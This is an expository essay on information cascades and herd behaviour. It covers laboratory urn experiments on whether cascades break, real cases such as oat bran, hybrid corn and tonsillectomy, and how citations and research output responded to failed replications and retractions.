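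Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers can herd to protect their reputations even if smart managers' signals agree no more than the facts alone would make them. If the first manager's choice makes success look likely, the second manager can expect that betting on failure will probably be wrong and look foolish. In the simplest symmetric case, managers who care only about their reputations make the same choices as people in an information cascade who care only about being right.

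A list of who chose what therefore can't always distinguish the two explanations. A reputational herd also isn't always hard to break, because in this simplest case modest public news can change which choice looks smart. It should become harder to break as it grows if standing out is riskier against a larger majority. Neill notes that someone may be willing to oppose a slight majority but not a large one. Such a herd might still break suddenly if a respected figure left and made it safe for others to leave.

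### How research differs from the model

Papers report evidence as well as choices, which should weaken cascades, but readers seldom learn everything that earlier researchers knew. In one version of the simple model in the 2021 review, each person sees the previous person's private signal as well as everyone's choices, yet wrong cascades can still form and last forever. This can also happen if learning someone's reasons takes even a little effort, because at some point it becomes easier to copy.

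Published results also mostly cover what people have already tried. Suppose one method is worth either 1 or −1 and another either 2 or −2, and everyone can see the result of every attempt. If the first method works and early evidence about the second is unpromising, people may keep using the first and never discover that the second is twice as good.

Unpublished failures cause more trouble because they make a weak record look strong. Suppose ten teams test a method, each test is right 70 percent of the time, and only the three favourable results are published. Readers who take these as the whole record will put the chance that the method is good at 93 percent. With the seven unfavourable results included, it would be 3 percent. Readers could infer the missing results if they knew that ten teams had tested the method, but they usually don't know how many did.

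Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which people see how many others have adopted a method but not how many have declined it, and don't know whether they are early or late. Only a cascade of adoption can form, and in a large population one is certain to form even if the method is bad. The problem is less severe if people know roughly how long the method has been available, because slow uptake then suggests that many have looked at it and declined.

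Unpublished negative results help a herd grow, but they may also make its end more abrupt. If one team publishes a negative result, others with similar results may feel free to publish theirs. The first publication could then have a much larger effect than its own evidence would justify, even though no one is acting on weak evidence.

Something similar happens in a model by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy that Bikhchandani and colleagues review. Firms keep receiving private signals about their projects and can see what other firms do. After a long uneventful period, many cancel their projects at about the same time, and they eventually make the right choice because they have gathered so much information. A sudden exit may therefore mean that private doubts had been building for years. Such an exit may not require a series of external shocks, since Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) obtain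 a full boom and bust from herding without one.

### Five questions to ask of a reversal

A cascade leaves a particular combination of traces, and five questions help to find them.

1. How many independent signals preceded the crowd? Papers that share a dataset, or people who followed the same leading group, add much less than their number suggests.
2. Did followers have contrary evidence and set it aside? This is the defining feature of a cascade and the hardest to document. Useful evidence would include old negative results or notes from the time, since people may exaggerate their early doubts once a topic has fallen out of favour.
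3. How strong was the shock compared with one researcher's own evidence? A careful study on many datasets may be worth dozens of private impressions, in which case a reversal tells us little about fragility.
4. Did people with no new evidence of their own move? They might have been following a leader. In the experiment by Drehmann and colleagues, people tended to follow the predecessor with the best earnings from earlier rounds, and these leaders were right 62 percent of the time, against 56 percent for participants overall.
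5. Did behaviour become varied, or did it switch to a new uniformity? A broken cascade should show some variety first, if only briefly. Lasting variety may have another cause, since Smith and Sørensen show that people who want different things can remain split for ever.

The main rival explanations are strong accumulated evidence, payoff externalities, reputation and the arrival of a better substitute.

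| | Cascade | Strong evidence | Payoff externalities | Reputation | Better substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signals before the crowd | Few | Many | Few or many | Few or many | Often many, since the old method may have worked |
| Contrary evidence among followers | Some had it and thought the crowd knew better | Little, or clearly outweighed by published results | Some had it but wanted the tools and jobs | Some had it and kept quiet | Little needed, since the old method need not have failed |
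| Strength of the shock | Can be as weak as one researcher's evidence | Must rival the whole earlier record | Must outweigh the benefits of staying together | Weak news may do if it makes leaving respectable | No bad news needed, but good evidence for the new method |
| People with no new evidence | Newcomers follow their own earlier impressions, then one another | Move only after reading the new results | Stay until enough others leave | Move after respected figures do | Move once they see the new method work |
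| Behaviour afterwards | Varied, then the old choice again or a new one | Settles where the evidence points | Little change, then a joint move to a new standard | A switch to the newly respectable view | A direct move to the new method |

Several explanations can be true at once, and some of their predictions overlap. For example, a large exodus after a weak shock fits both a cascade and a reputational herd. Evidence of why people had kept their doubts to themselves would distinguish the two. In a cascade, they sincerely believed that the crowd knew better, whereas in a reputational herd they may have thought it was wrong all along.

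## Laboratory tests of whether cascades break

Nobody can determine afterwards what private signals the members of a real herd had, so experimenters assign the signals themselves. They know what each participant saw, how reliable it was and what a rational person would have done with it, and can therefore count how often people break a cascade when, in theory, they should. They use "cascade" a little loosely, for any run of guesses long enough that a rational participant would ignore their own signal, whether or not the actual participants do.

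### Two urns and a few public draws

Anderson and Holt published the first such experiment in 1997, in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. One of two urns was chosen at random, with equal odds. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held the reverse. Six participants took turns guessing which urn had been chosen. Each had seen one private draw from it and all the earlier guesses, and earned two dollars for a correct guess. A draw indicated the correct urn two times in three, so a cascade should have started if the first two guesses matched.

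Cascades formed, but less reliably than in the 1992 model. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, reanalyzed the data and found that participants who should have ignored their own draw did so about 70 percent of the time. The figure was 64 percent after two identical guesses and 80 percent after five. In the model, it would be 100 percent in both cases.

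Anderson and Holt's second experiment added one or two public draws after the fourth guess, so it comes close to directly testing whether modest public news can break a cascade. Each draw from these urns doubles or halves the odds. If participants with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin, two matching guesses put the odds at 2.5 to 1 in favor of the urn guessed. A public draw and a private draw that both contradict the herd divide those odds by four, to below even, so the next person should abandon the herd. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues counted 13 situations in which a participant held several draws against the herd, and the cascade collapsed in 5 of them.

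This result is only weak evidence against the theory, because with just 13 cases, a true collapse rate anywhere from about 15 to 70 percent would fit. The prediction also depends on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they follow their own signal in that situation, two matching guesses put the odds at 4 to 1 and two contrary draws only bring them back to even, so someone who stays with the herd has made no mistake.

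### Better-informed people who followed anyway

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues designed an experiment without this ambiguity. They recruited 96 students at the University of Strasbourg and split each session of sixteen into two lines. Nine people in the "low line" guessed in turn, each with a signal that was right two times in three. From the third position onwards, the seven people in the "high line" saw the same guesses at the same moments, but their signals were right four times in five. Nobody saw the high line's guesses. All participants knew how accurate both kinds of signal were. A correct guess earned 10 francs and a wrong one cost 5.

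Urn A was also slightly more likely than urn B, at 55 percent to 45, so a rational participant is never indifferent between them. The odds start at 1.22 in favour of A. A first guess of A can come only from an *a* signal, which doubles the odds to 2.44. If the next person draws a *b*, the odds fall back to 1.22 and they still guess A, so a single guess is enough to start a cascade on A. A cascade on B takes two guesses. A high-line participant's signal multiplies or divides the odds by four instead of two. A *b* signal therefore cuts the odds from 2.44 to 0.61, and that participant should guess B, whether one person or eight have guessed A.

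The signals in the experiment should have produced 107 such breaks. In rounds that had matched the theory's predictions until then, high-line participants with contrary signals broke the cascade only a third of the time. Herd length made a large difference, as it did in the low line.

| Accuracy of the contrary signal | Herd so far | Share who should follow the herd | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
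| 2/3 | One guess, for the likelier urn | All | 24% |
| 2/3 | Lead of two | All | 64% |
| 2/3 | Lead of seven | All | 100% |
| 4/5 | Lead of up to three | None | Half or fewer |
| 4/5 | Five or more identical guesses | None | 85% |

In half of the sessions, participants also stated how likely they thought each urn was, for a small payment that rewarded accuracy. They did well when they had no earlier guesses to interpret. After an *a* signal at the very start, their average answer was 66 percent, close to the 71 percent given by Bayes' rule. Once a cascade had begun, the correct probability no longer changed, but participants' confidence in the herd rose with every further guess, roughly as it would if each earlier person had followed only their own signal. This is the naive inference that Eyster and Rabin describe. After about three identical guesses, high-line participants trusted the herd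 more than their own better signal. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs 97 percent of the time, so they seem to have followed the herd because they thought it was right, rather than to conform.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues trace these beliefs to imperfect reasoning about other people. Their model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the expected payoffs from the two guesses, a participant guesses A with probability

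$$\frac{e^{\lambda U_A}}{e^{\lambda U_A} + e^{\lambda U_B}}$$

When $\lambda$ is zero the guess is a coin toss, and when it is very large the participant almost never errs. The model has one $\lambda$ for how people choose, another for how they think their predecessors choose, and a third for how they think those predecessors judge the people before them. The fitted values suggest that participants knew their predecessors had learned from earlier guesses, but underestimated how much. They thought their predecessors put little trust in earlier guesses and relied mainly on their own signals, so each new guess looked like fresh evidence.

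People in the low line thought their predecessors were more error-prone than themselves, which would explain why they discounted short runs. But those in the high line took the low line's guesses more or less at face value, thinking it less error-prone than themselves.

### Was it a mistake to follow?

Following the herd made more sense than the theory implies. Since people in the low line often stuck to their own signals, a run of matching guesses was stronger evidence than it would be in the model. We can estimate how much stronger from the rates in the table. If 24 percent of people with a contrary signal follow a first guess of A, the second person guesses A about 75 percent of the time when A is right and 49 percent when it is wrong. That raises the odds on A from 2.44 to about 3.7. A third guess of A, with 64 percent following, raises them to about 4.3. A contrary signal of accuracy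 4/5 divides the odds by four, which leaves them just above even, so after the third guess a high-line participant who knew how the others behaved should have followed them. In the experiment the high line was right 78 percent of the time, slightly better than the 76 percent it would have scored by following the theory.

Later guesses add very little information, because by then nearly everyone follows the earlier ones. After five guesses, the odds that the herd is right are perhaps 5 to 1. Somebody who treated all five guesses as independent evidence would put the odds at 39 to 1, and would stay with the herd even against much stronger evidence than a signal that is right 4/5 of the time.

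March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, found that this overconfidence can lead to severe losses. When participants with high-quality private signals saw a handful of identical guesses that contradicted those signals, they followed the herd more than a rational person would. March and Ziegelmeyer report that these participants would have done better without seeing anyone else's guesses. The strength of the contrary signal may explain the difference from the Strasbourg result. If the herd's guesses imply odds of 5 to 1, they narrowly outweigh a signal that is right four times in five, but a signal that is right nine times in ten should easily outweigh them.

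A model of intuitive judgement explains the excessive herding in the 2018 experiments, but it doesn't predict another of March and Ziegelmeyer's findings, that people were more reluctant to go against a low-quality signal than a medium-quality one.

### Cascades that collapse and form again

The Strasbourg experiment can't show what happens after somebody breaks a cascade, because nobody saw the high line's guesses. Experiments with much longer sequences can show this. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) had students at Caltech and UCLA guess in sequences of 20 or 40, with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. They called the resulting cascades "ephemeral".

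These counts come from an early version of the paper, from 2004. In theory, practically every sequence should have contained one cascade that lasted to the end, but Goeree and colleagues found such a cascade in only 25 of 322 sequences. The typical sequence had between three and eight cascades, most of them short. In the 40-guess sequences with the better signals, 53 percent had an unbroken cascade after six guesses, 32 percent after twenty and 13 percent after forty. Anderson and Holt's sequences stopped after six guesses, so many of their cascades may have survived only because the game ended.

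When someone broke a cascade, their own signal contradicted it 84 percent of the time. A break was therefore informative about that person's signal, and the people who came next responded to it by following their own signals about three times in four.

After a wrong cascade broke, the same wrong cascade re-formed about 79 percent of the time and a right one replaced it only about 21 percent of the time, despite what the paper's title might suggest. The process was still self-correcting on balance, because fewer than 6 percent of the right cascades that broke gave way to a wrong one. As a result, 63 percent of the reversals were corrections, even though there were many more right cascades than wrong ones that could have reversed.

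Cascades broke far more often than they reversed, and a simple benchmark shows how strongly the old herd still influenced guesses after a break. If everyone had then followed their own signal until one urn was again two guesses ahead, with signals right six times in nine, 53 percent of broken wrong cascades would have been corrected. In the experiments, 31 percent were corrected in the shorter sequences and 20 percent in the longer ones.

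Late cascades were right more often than early ones, and people with misleading signals guessed better as a sequence went on. In two sequences, though, every guess was wrong.

Goeree and colleagues explain why cascades constantly broke with the same kind of error model as the Strasbourg study, plus a tendency to give one's own signal too much weight. They estimate that participants counted their own signal as about two and a half signals. A participant who does this treats a signal that is right 67 percent of the time as if it were right about 85 percent of the time, which is easily enough to make them go against two or three earlier guesses.

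Cascades also lasted longer when signals were more accurate. A cascade that never broke occurred in 5 of 172 sequences when signals were right five times in nine, in 20 of 150 when they were right six times in nine, and in 28 of 30 in one extra session when they were right three times in four. The 1992 model predicts almost no difference between the first two accuracy levels. The cascades that repeatedly broke in these experiments were therefore mostly among people who each had very little information.

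### Why short herds break and long ones hold

Goeree and colleagues call cascades "ephemeral" and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues call them "not fragile", mostly because they ask different questions. Goeree and colleagues ask whether a cascade survives dozens of chances to break, while Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ask how likely it is to break on a given chance. If a herd is right, a third of newcomers have a contrary signal. If only one in five of those acts on it, each newcomer joins with a probability of 93 percent, which makes the herd look very solid. But the chance that 38 newcomers in a row all join is about 7 percent.

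In both data sets, a cascade became less likely to collapse the longer it had lasted. For the long sequences, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues put the chance of collapse at under 10 percent after a dozen identical guesses, when signals were right two-thirds of the time. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2005) also found that longer cascades were more stable in *Are longer cascades more stable?*, which pools games from several laboratories. The games differed in signal accuracy and available choices, but people were more willing to follow a bigger crowd in all of them, including those in which the theory predicts the reverse.

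Short herds break more easily than the 1992 model predicts, because people stick to their own signals, and long herds break less easily, because people treat every additional follower as additional evidence. Sticking to their own signals also contributes to the later stability, because early holdouts make the herd's record more informative than it would otherwise be.

People's tendency to cling to their own signal has turned out to be milder than it first appeared. Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 experiments found that people went against their own signal less than half the time when doing so would have paid more. A 2013 reanalysis of a larger data set found the same bias, but a smaller one. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and also cites De Filippis and colleagues (2022), who found that people overweight their own signal only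 when it conflicts with what others have done.

Some people may even stick to their own signals deliberately. In *Altruistic Observational Learning*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2016) ran two lines of participants with equally good signals. Later participants could see the guesses of only one line. When the case for following the herd was only moderately strong, people whose guesses were visible stuck to their own signals significantly more often. They seem to have accepted a small expected loss to inform later participants. The difference disappeared when the case for following was strong. Long cascades in this experiment accumulated substantial public information, and participants earned more as a result.

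### When the evidence itself is public

In all these experiments people see one another's guesses but not the signals behind them. Agranov and colleagues studied a case closer to published science. In the main version, groups of eight people guessed the majority colour of an urn twenty times. Each person got a new draw every round, which matched the majority colour 60 percent of the time. In some groups everyone could see everyone's draws. Among these, the researchers compared groups that saw only the draws with groups that also saw one another's past guesses.

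Other participants' guesses contained no information beyond the draws, so a rational participant had nothing to gain from seeing them and a naive one could be misled. Yet people who saw the guesses were correct about 5 percent more often, and they agreed with one another more. They did better because they used others' guesses to check their own reading of the draws, mainly when the two colours were nearly level. In those cases, accuracy rose from 73 to 79 percent. People followed the draws and almost ignored others' guesses when one colour was well ahead.

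This suggests that imitation does limited harm where people can see the evidence clearly. It also suggests that the risk is greater in most young research topics, where the evidence is unclear.

Agranov and colleagues also tested whether larger groups do better. Groups of eight did better than groups of four when people could see others' draws and guesses, but the two sizes did equally well when people could see only guesses.

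Imitation can make decisions worse as well as waste information. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people guessed four at a time. People in the second wave have all seen the same first wave, so their guesses partly repeat it. To avoid counting the first wave several times, someone in the third wave should sometimes guess against it. Participants rarely did, and on average they would have done better to ignore everyone else. Research groups that start projects at about the same time, after reading the same few papers, are in a similar position.

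Other experiments study matters of taste, which have no correct answer. In the Music Lab study of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered visitors 48 unfamiliar songs in several parallel online markets, some of which showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. However, a 2022 reanalysis by Van de Rijt found that popularity moved closer to the songs' appeal without social influence as choices accumulated, so these herds also partly corrected themselves.

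Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 language models, which read song lyrics and made recommendations. On average, the model populations drifted four to nine times as far from their independent choices as people had, and they were less able to recover. Models that reason step by step herded less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs appeared in order of popularity. The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to music rather than reading lyrics. These results would matter for research topics if AI agents came to choose topics based on what other agents had chosen.

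### From urns to research topics

The participants in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums. Expertise alone probably doesn't prevent cascades. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention a 2007 comparison of students with professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, which found cascades among the professionals too. Several other differences between a laboratory and a research field matter more, and their effects don't all go in the same direction.

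In the laboratory, participants know exactly how good their signals are. A researcher who tries a popular method and gets nothing doesn't know whether the method failed or their code has a mistake. That doubt gives them an extra reason to defer to a large crowd, which could make long herds in research even steadier than those in Strasbourg. Publishing failed attempts should make herds less steady, since Agranov's participants paid little attention to one another's guesses once the shared draws were clear.

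Experimenters also give participants contrary evidence for free, whereas in research somebody has to decide to produce it. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025), a theoretical paper, examines whether anyone has a private reason to create the public information that could overturn a cascade, and how long the opportunity to do so lasts. A 2004 laboratory experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker is somewhat encouraging. Participants could buy a private signal for a small fee. In theory only the first person should have bought one, but many others did too. Curiosity, or distrust of other people's judgement, kept new evidence coming in. It is unclear whether these motives would be enough if producing the evidence took several months of work.

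Like the people in the 1992 model, participants usually decide only once per round and have no reputation or software to protect. The results therefore apply better to newcomers, such as students picking a first project, than to established researchers.

For those newcomers, the findings suggest that one person's doubts can easily upset a topic with three or four adopters, whereas a topic with hundreds should survive an ordinary disappointing result, even one backed by fairly good evidence. The experiments provide the least evidence about public news, which matters most in the 1992 model. Nearly all the dissenting evidence in them was private, and only Anderson and Holt's 13 cases test what happens when everyone sees the bad news at once. After a public announcement, each doubter also knows that others have heard the same thing, which no high-line participant in Strasbourg could know. Still,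 if a large and long-standing herd of researchers did break up soon after one announcement, the laboratory results suggest that the announcement probably carried much stronger evidence than one person's private signal, or reached people who already had unfavourable results of their own.

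## Oat bran, failed replications and retractions

Outside the laboratory, many people often hear the same bad news at once. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrated their 1992 model with real cases, including oat bran, hybrid corn and the removal of children's tonsils. They chose these examples partly because the behaviour looked arbitrary and was easily reversed, so we can't use them to estimate how common fragile herds are. They are, however, the cases in which the theory is most likely to be right.

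### Twenty people and a breakfast cereal

In the late 1980s, Americans started eating oat bran, the outer layer of the oat grain, because medical reports suggested that it lowered cholesterol. A government campaign against high cholesterol and a diet book by Robert Kowalski added to the demand. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Oat Bran*, Quaker Oats sold 1 million pounds of oat-bran hot cereal in 1987 and more than 20 million in 1989. The same newspaper reported in *Shoppers Rushing to Buy Oat Bran* (1989) that the supermarket chain Safeway at one point couldn't keep the Quaker brand in stock.

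In January 1990, the New England Journal of Medicine published *Comparison of the effects of oat bran and low-fiber wheat*, a trial by Swain, Rouse and colleagues (1990). Twenty healthy adults added oat bran to their diet for one six-week period and a low-fibre wheat product for another, without knowing which was which. Their cholesterol fell by 7 to 8 percent on both. According to NEJM Clinician (1990), the journal's digest for doctors, the likely reason was that people ate less saturated fat and cholesterol while taking either supplement.

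Quaker's oat-bran sales dropped by half, and one entrepreneur's oat-bran muffin business disappeared. Frank Sacks, one of the researchers, told reporters that oat bran does not lower cholesterol. But the study's participants averaged about 30 years old, and in The Globe and Mail's *Boston researchers chew up oat bran as cholesterol fighter* (1990), another scientist, Jenkins, asked whether older people with high cholesterol might respond differently.

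*Oat bran cereal lowers serum total and LDL cholesterol* (September 1990) reported that a cereal that supplied 25 grams of oat bran a day lowered total cholesterol by 5.4 percent compared with corn flakes. *Lipid responses of hypercholesterolemic men to oat-bran and wheat-bran intake* (1991) described a trial in which 20 men with high cholesterol lived on a hospital ward and ate controlled diets. After three weeks, oat bran had lowered total cholesterol by 12.8 percent, while wheat bran had no significant effect.

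Critics of the first trial had also blamed the dose. *Oat Bran and Serum Cholesterol* (1990), a letter to the journal, pointed out that participants ate an average of only 38.9 grams a day instead of the intended 100. This seems the weaker objection, because 25 grams was enough in the September trial. In January 1997, according to Newswise's *Oh What Those Oats Did*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted that soluble fibre from oats lowers the risk of heart disease and granted Quaker the first health claim for a specific food.

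A trial of twenty people halved sales of oat bran, which had been popular nationwide, but this reversal doesn't closely match the fragility in Result 3 of the 1992 paper. That result concerns news that is weaker than one person's private signal, and shoppers had hardly any private signals because they couldn't feel their own cholesterol. A shopper who had blood tests before and after switching to oat bran would probably have seen an improvement, simply because the cereal had replaced something fattier. Thousands of shoppers could have wrongly credited the oat bran in this way, so their experiences wouldn't add up as independent signals do. The trial compared oat bran with a wheat diet, a comparison the shoppers didn't have.

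It is also doubtful that shoppers were copying one another. USDA Economic Research Service figures on breakfast cereals in general suggest that they were responding to advertising instead. Evidence linking high-fibre diets to lower cancer rates grew between 1978 and 1984, but shoppers did not move towards high-fibre cereals until producers started advertising the health benefits in late 1984. The average fibre content of the cereal they bought then rose by 7 percent between 1985 and 1987. If oat bran followed the same pattern, its buyers were mostly responding to a shared public message, and a second one changed their minds.

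The herd did not reverse either. If the 50 percent drop applied evenly across Quaker's products, the company was still selling about ten times as much oat-bran hot cereal as in 1987. Sales had steadied about a year later. The sales figures don't show who stopped buying, but some may have been healthy young people who had understood the news correctly.

The main text of the 1992 paper uses oat bran as a warning that sketchy early news can set off a fad and do more harm than good. A footnote covers the trial and the partial rehabilitation. The main text makes better use of the example, because the boom began with public reports that were too weak to justify people's confidence in them.

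### Corn that nobody wanted to eat

The corn example comes from Apodaca's 1952 study of 84 growers in a New Mexico village, which Bikhchandani and colleagues summarize. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one. Nobody used it in 1945, 60 percent of growers used it in 1947, and only 3 percent did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this a possible case of an incorrect cascade that gave way to the correct one.

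The rise could have been a cascade, but neighbors could easily see a tripled harvest, and it would persuade even a grower who had no interest in following the crowd. The fall fits the model poorly, because the model assumes that people learn nothing from adopting something. Families in the village learned what the corn was like by adopting the seed, and they could hardly be wrong about whether they enjoyed eating it. By 1949 as many as fifty households had tried it.

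So this herd broke because its members had learned a great deal, and it belongs under strong evidence in the checklist for telling cascades from other causes. A few growers may have given up the seed only because their neighbours had. Finding out would have required asking each family whether it stopped before or after its first bad meal.

In a second corn example, Iowa farmers adopted hybrid seed between 1928 and 1941. Ryan and Gross interviewed them and found that they planted the seed an average of nine years after first hearing of it. The farmers' most common reason for adopting it was that their neighbours had. Bikhchandani and colleagues interpret the delay as a cascade of rejection that further good news eventually broke. The interviews are decent evidence that farmers learned from their neighbours, but much weaker evidence of fragility. A cascade that lasts nine years isn't obviously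 fragile, and cautious farmers might have waited to see several harvests even without a cascade.

Tonsillectomy looks more like a cascade than either kind of corn. For decades, surgeons performed it more or less routinely on millions of children, without controlled studies to support it. In 1938 the rate in some parts of England was half the national average and in others three times the average. The only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion, as one would expect if doctors in each area had copied a few early colleagues. The operation eventually declined, and a 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites the rise and fall of surgical fads as examples of fragility. But tonsillectomy survived a good deal of criticism despite resting on very little information. An English medical committee had complained that surgeons were performing it as a routine ritual "for no particular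 reason", yet in the late 1960s and 1970s it was still six times as common in New England as in Sweden.

### After a replication fails

The standard form of public bad news in science is a failed replication, in which researchers repeat an earlier study and don't get the same result. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, examined four psychological findings that had failed to replicate. They chose cases in which the new evidence was much better than the old. Each replication involved many laboratories, had a plan registered in advance, and used a sample 23 to 211 times larger than the original.

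The two best-known findings were facial feedback, the idea that making a smiling expression makes things seem funnier, and ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for the next task. The ego-depletion effect was about two standard deviations in the original study, which is very large for psychology, but only 0.04 in the replication. Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 articles that cited the original studies before or after the replications, and judged whether each citation was favourable.

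| | Facial feedback | Ego depletion |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the original study | 92 | 67 |
| Participants in the replication (2016) | 2,124 | 2,141 |
| Citations of the original in 2015 | 56 | 191 |
| Citations of the original in 2019 | 41 | 199 |
| Favourable citations before the replication | 88% | 79% |
| Favourable citations after it | 78% | 77% |
| Articles in 2019 that also cited the replication | 41% | 18% |

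The original article on facial feedback lost about a quarter of its yearly citations, while other articles from the same journal and year were gaining citations. The original article on ego depletion lost almost none. For both findings, most articles that cited the original didn't mention the replication.

Across all the cases, 60 articles cited both the original study and its replication but treated the original favourably. About half of these explicitly defended the original, usually by arguing that the replication had used different methods, and the rest gave no explicit defence. The objection about methods has some merit for ego depletion, because the replicating laboratories used a modified computer task instead of the procedure from the famous 1998 study.

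Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied a broader sample of 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. By the end of 2019, the papers that had failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that had replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it didn't change significantly after the failures became public. Only 12 percent of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure. But the follow-up was short for some papers, and the count of acknowledgements for those from *Nature* and *Science* covers a single year. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, which covers 95 replications in psychology, also reports little sign that citations adjusted to the replication results.

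Many experts apparently had doubts already. Before the replications, researchers in the field had bet on the results in prediction markets, and the prices predicted well which findings would hold up. The findings that the bettors distrusted also had more citations. This comes close to the evidence of private doubts called for in the checklist, but nobody knows whether the bettors were also the people citing the papers.

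It may be reasonable to dismiss one failed replication. The blog Replication Index discusses a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of the originally significant claims replicated, and notes that some of the failures could be false negatives. How much a failure should count depends on the replication's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. With 50 percent power, a replication fails half the time if the effect is real and about 97.5 percent of the time if there is no effect, under the usual test for a significant result in the original direction. A failure therefore roughly halves the odds that the effect is real. This is slightly weaker evidence than the 70 percent private signal in the running example, which divides the odds by 2.33. With 95 percent power, a failure divides the odds by almost twenty.

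The replications that Hardwicke and colleagues studied were at the strong end of this range. With over 2,000 participants, they were very unlikely to miss effects of the original size if their procedures were sound. Result 3 implies that much weaker news should have broken a cascade. Yet citations to the original findings barely changed, so if there were herds behind those findings, those herds were hard to break.

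The theory could still hold if the news was not public in the sense the model requires, since many authors who left out the replication may never have heard of it. Citations of a less famous ego-depletion study from 2014, which introduced the computer task that the laboratories adapted, suggest this. The study had only 36 citations by the end of 2019, and more than 88 percent of the articles that cited it after the replication year also cited the replication. Presumably these authors worked closely on the subject, whereas many who cited the famous study needed a reference for a passing remark.

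### When a paper is withdrawn

A retraction is harder to overlook, because the journal itself withdraws the paper. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, studied 1,104 biomedical retractions. The withdrawn papers lost 69 percent of their citations compared with neighbouring articles in the same journals. This response is much larger than the response to failed replications, and it is easy to justify, since researchers have little reason to build on a withdrawn result.

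Azoulay and colleagues found that other people's papers on the same topic as a retracted paper lost about 6 percent of their citations. They identified these related papers by subject keywords, which professional indexers assign, and left out any that shared an author with the retracted paper. As controls, they used the articles printed just before and after each related paper. The related papers lost no citations when the reason for the retraction didn't cast doubt on the findings, as with most cases of plagiarism or a publisher's mistake, so readers evidently paid some attention to the reason.

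Azoulay and colleagues also counted new papers, which are a better guide to what scientists chose to work on. They did this for retractions in which fraud or a serious error left nothing to build on. After such a retraction, the number of new papers on the topic was about 27 percent lower than the trend in comparable fields would imply, and the number of grants from the US National Institutes of Health fell by about 68 percent. The two figures partly overlap, because the researchers counted a grant only if it led to a paper on the topic within three years. A scientist who kept a grant but changed topics would therefore be counted as lost funding.

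These "fields" are also very small. They average about four new papers a year, so a 27 percent drop is roughly one fewer paper a year.

After a retraction, related papers in "hot" fields lost 14.4 percent of their citations, against 3.4 percent elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues called a field hot if it was in the top quarter for the share of its papers published in the last few years before the retraction. The difference fits cascade theory if fast-growing topics attract people who haven't examined the evidence themselves. But interest in a topic may decline anyway after a burst of activity, and the control articles came from the same journal issues, not from equally hot fields. Competition could also explain the difference, since researchers on a crowded topic may have more attractive alternatives nearby.

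Azoulay and colleagues consider two explanations for the damage to neighbouring work. Scientists may learn from a retraction that the topic is less promising than they thought. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön faked results at Bell Labs on transistors made from organic materials, and later attempts to build on them suggested that those materials couldn't produce the effect at all. Alternatively, scientists may worry that staying in the field will hurt their reputations. After the South Korean researcher Woo-Suk Hwang made fraudulent claims about cloned human stem cells, other scientists avoided everything connected with the work for several years, although part of it later proved useful.

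Reputation seems to account for at least part of the effect. Among retractions that left nothing to build on, related papers lost citations when the cause was fraud but not when it was an honest mistake. Scientists in companies cut their citations of the retracted papers as sharply as academics did, but they cited the related papers almost as often as before, while academics cited them about 5 percent less. If the retractions had shown that the topics were dead ends, companies hoping to make products from them should have left at least as quickly as academics. The stigma also affects the scientists themselves. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) found that when a scientist had a paper retracted, citations of that scientist's earlier, unretracted papers fell by 10 percent.

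However, fraud can carry information as well as stigma. One case might reasonably lead people to suspect that other researchers on the topic have cheated too, whereas one contaminated sample would not.

### Citing a finding and working on it

Most of these numbers describe citations, which are a poor measure of what researchers choose to study. Adding a citation takes a few seconds and commits the author to nothing. A third of the articles that Hardwicke and colleagues read were reviews, commentaries or similar pieces with no new data. A psychologist could have stopped studying ego depletion in 2016 but kept mentioning it approvingly in introductions for the rest of their career. An analysis of citations would class those mentions as support, while it might class as criticism the work of another psychologist who spent years on ego depletion because of the failed replication, trying to find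 conditions that produce the effect.

With that caution, the two kinds of bad news fit the checklist differently. Failed replications were often a strong shock, and experts could anticipate the failures, but citations hardly changed. This pattern is the opposite of fragility in the 1992 sense. It is closer to the stubborn herd that forms when people mistake repetition for evidence, or to a literature in which many researchers cite famous papers without following later work on them.

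Retractions look more like a fragile cascade. A retraction is strong evidence about the withdrawn paper and usually much weaker evidence about neighbouring topics, yet scientists produced noticeably less work on those topics. In the running example, about two thirds of herds that receive one piece of bad news quickly return to their earlier choice. Under the model, an average over hundreds of topics should therefore show at least a partial recovery, unless each retraction carried far more evidence than one private signal. But Azoulay and colleagues followed the topics for up to ten years and found that the shortfall kept growing. The retreat was also concentrated among academics and followed fraud more than error. This pattern fits damaged reputations better than a broken cascade.

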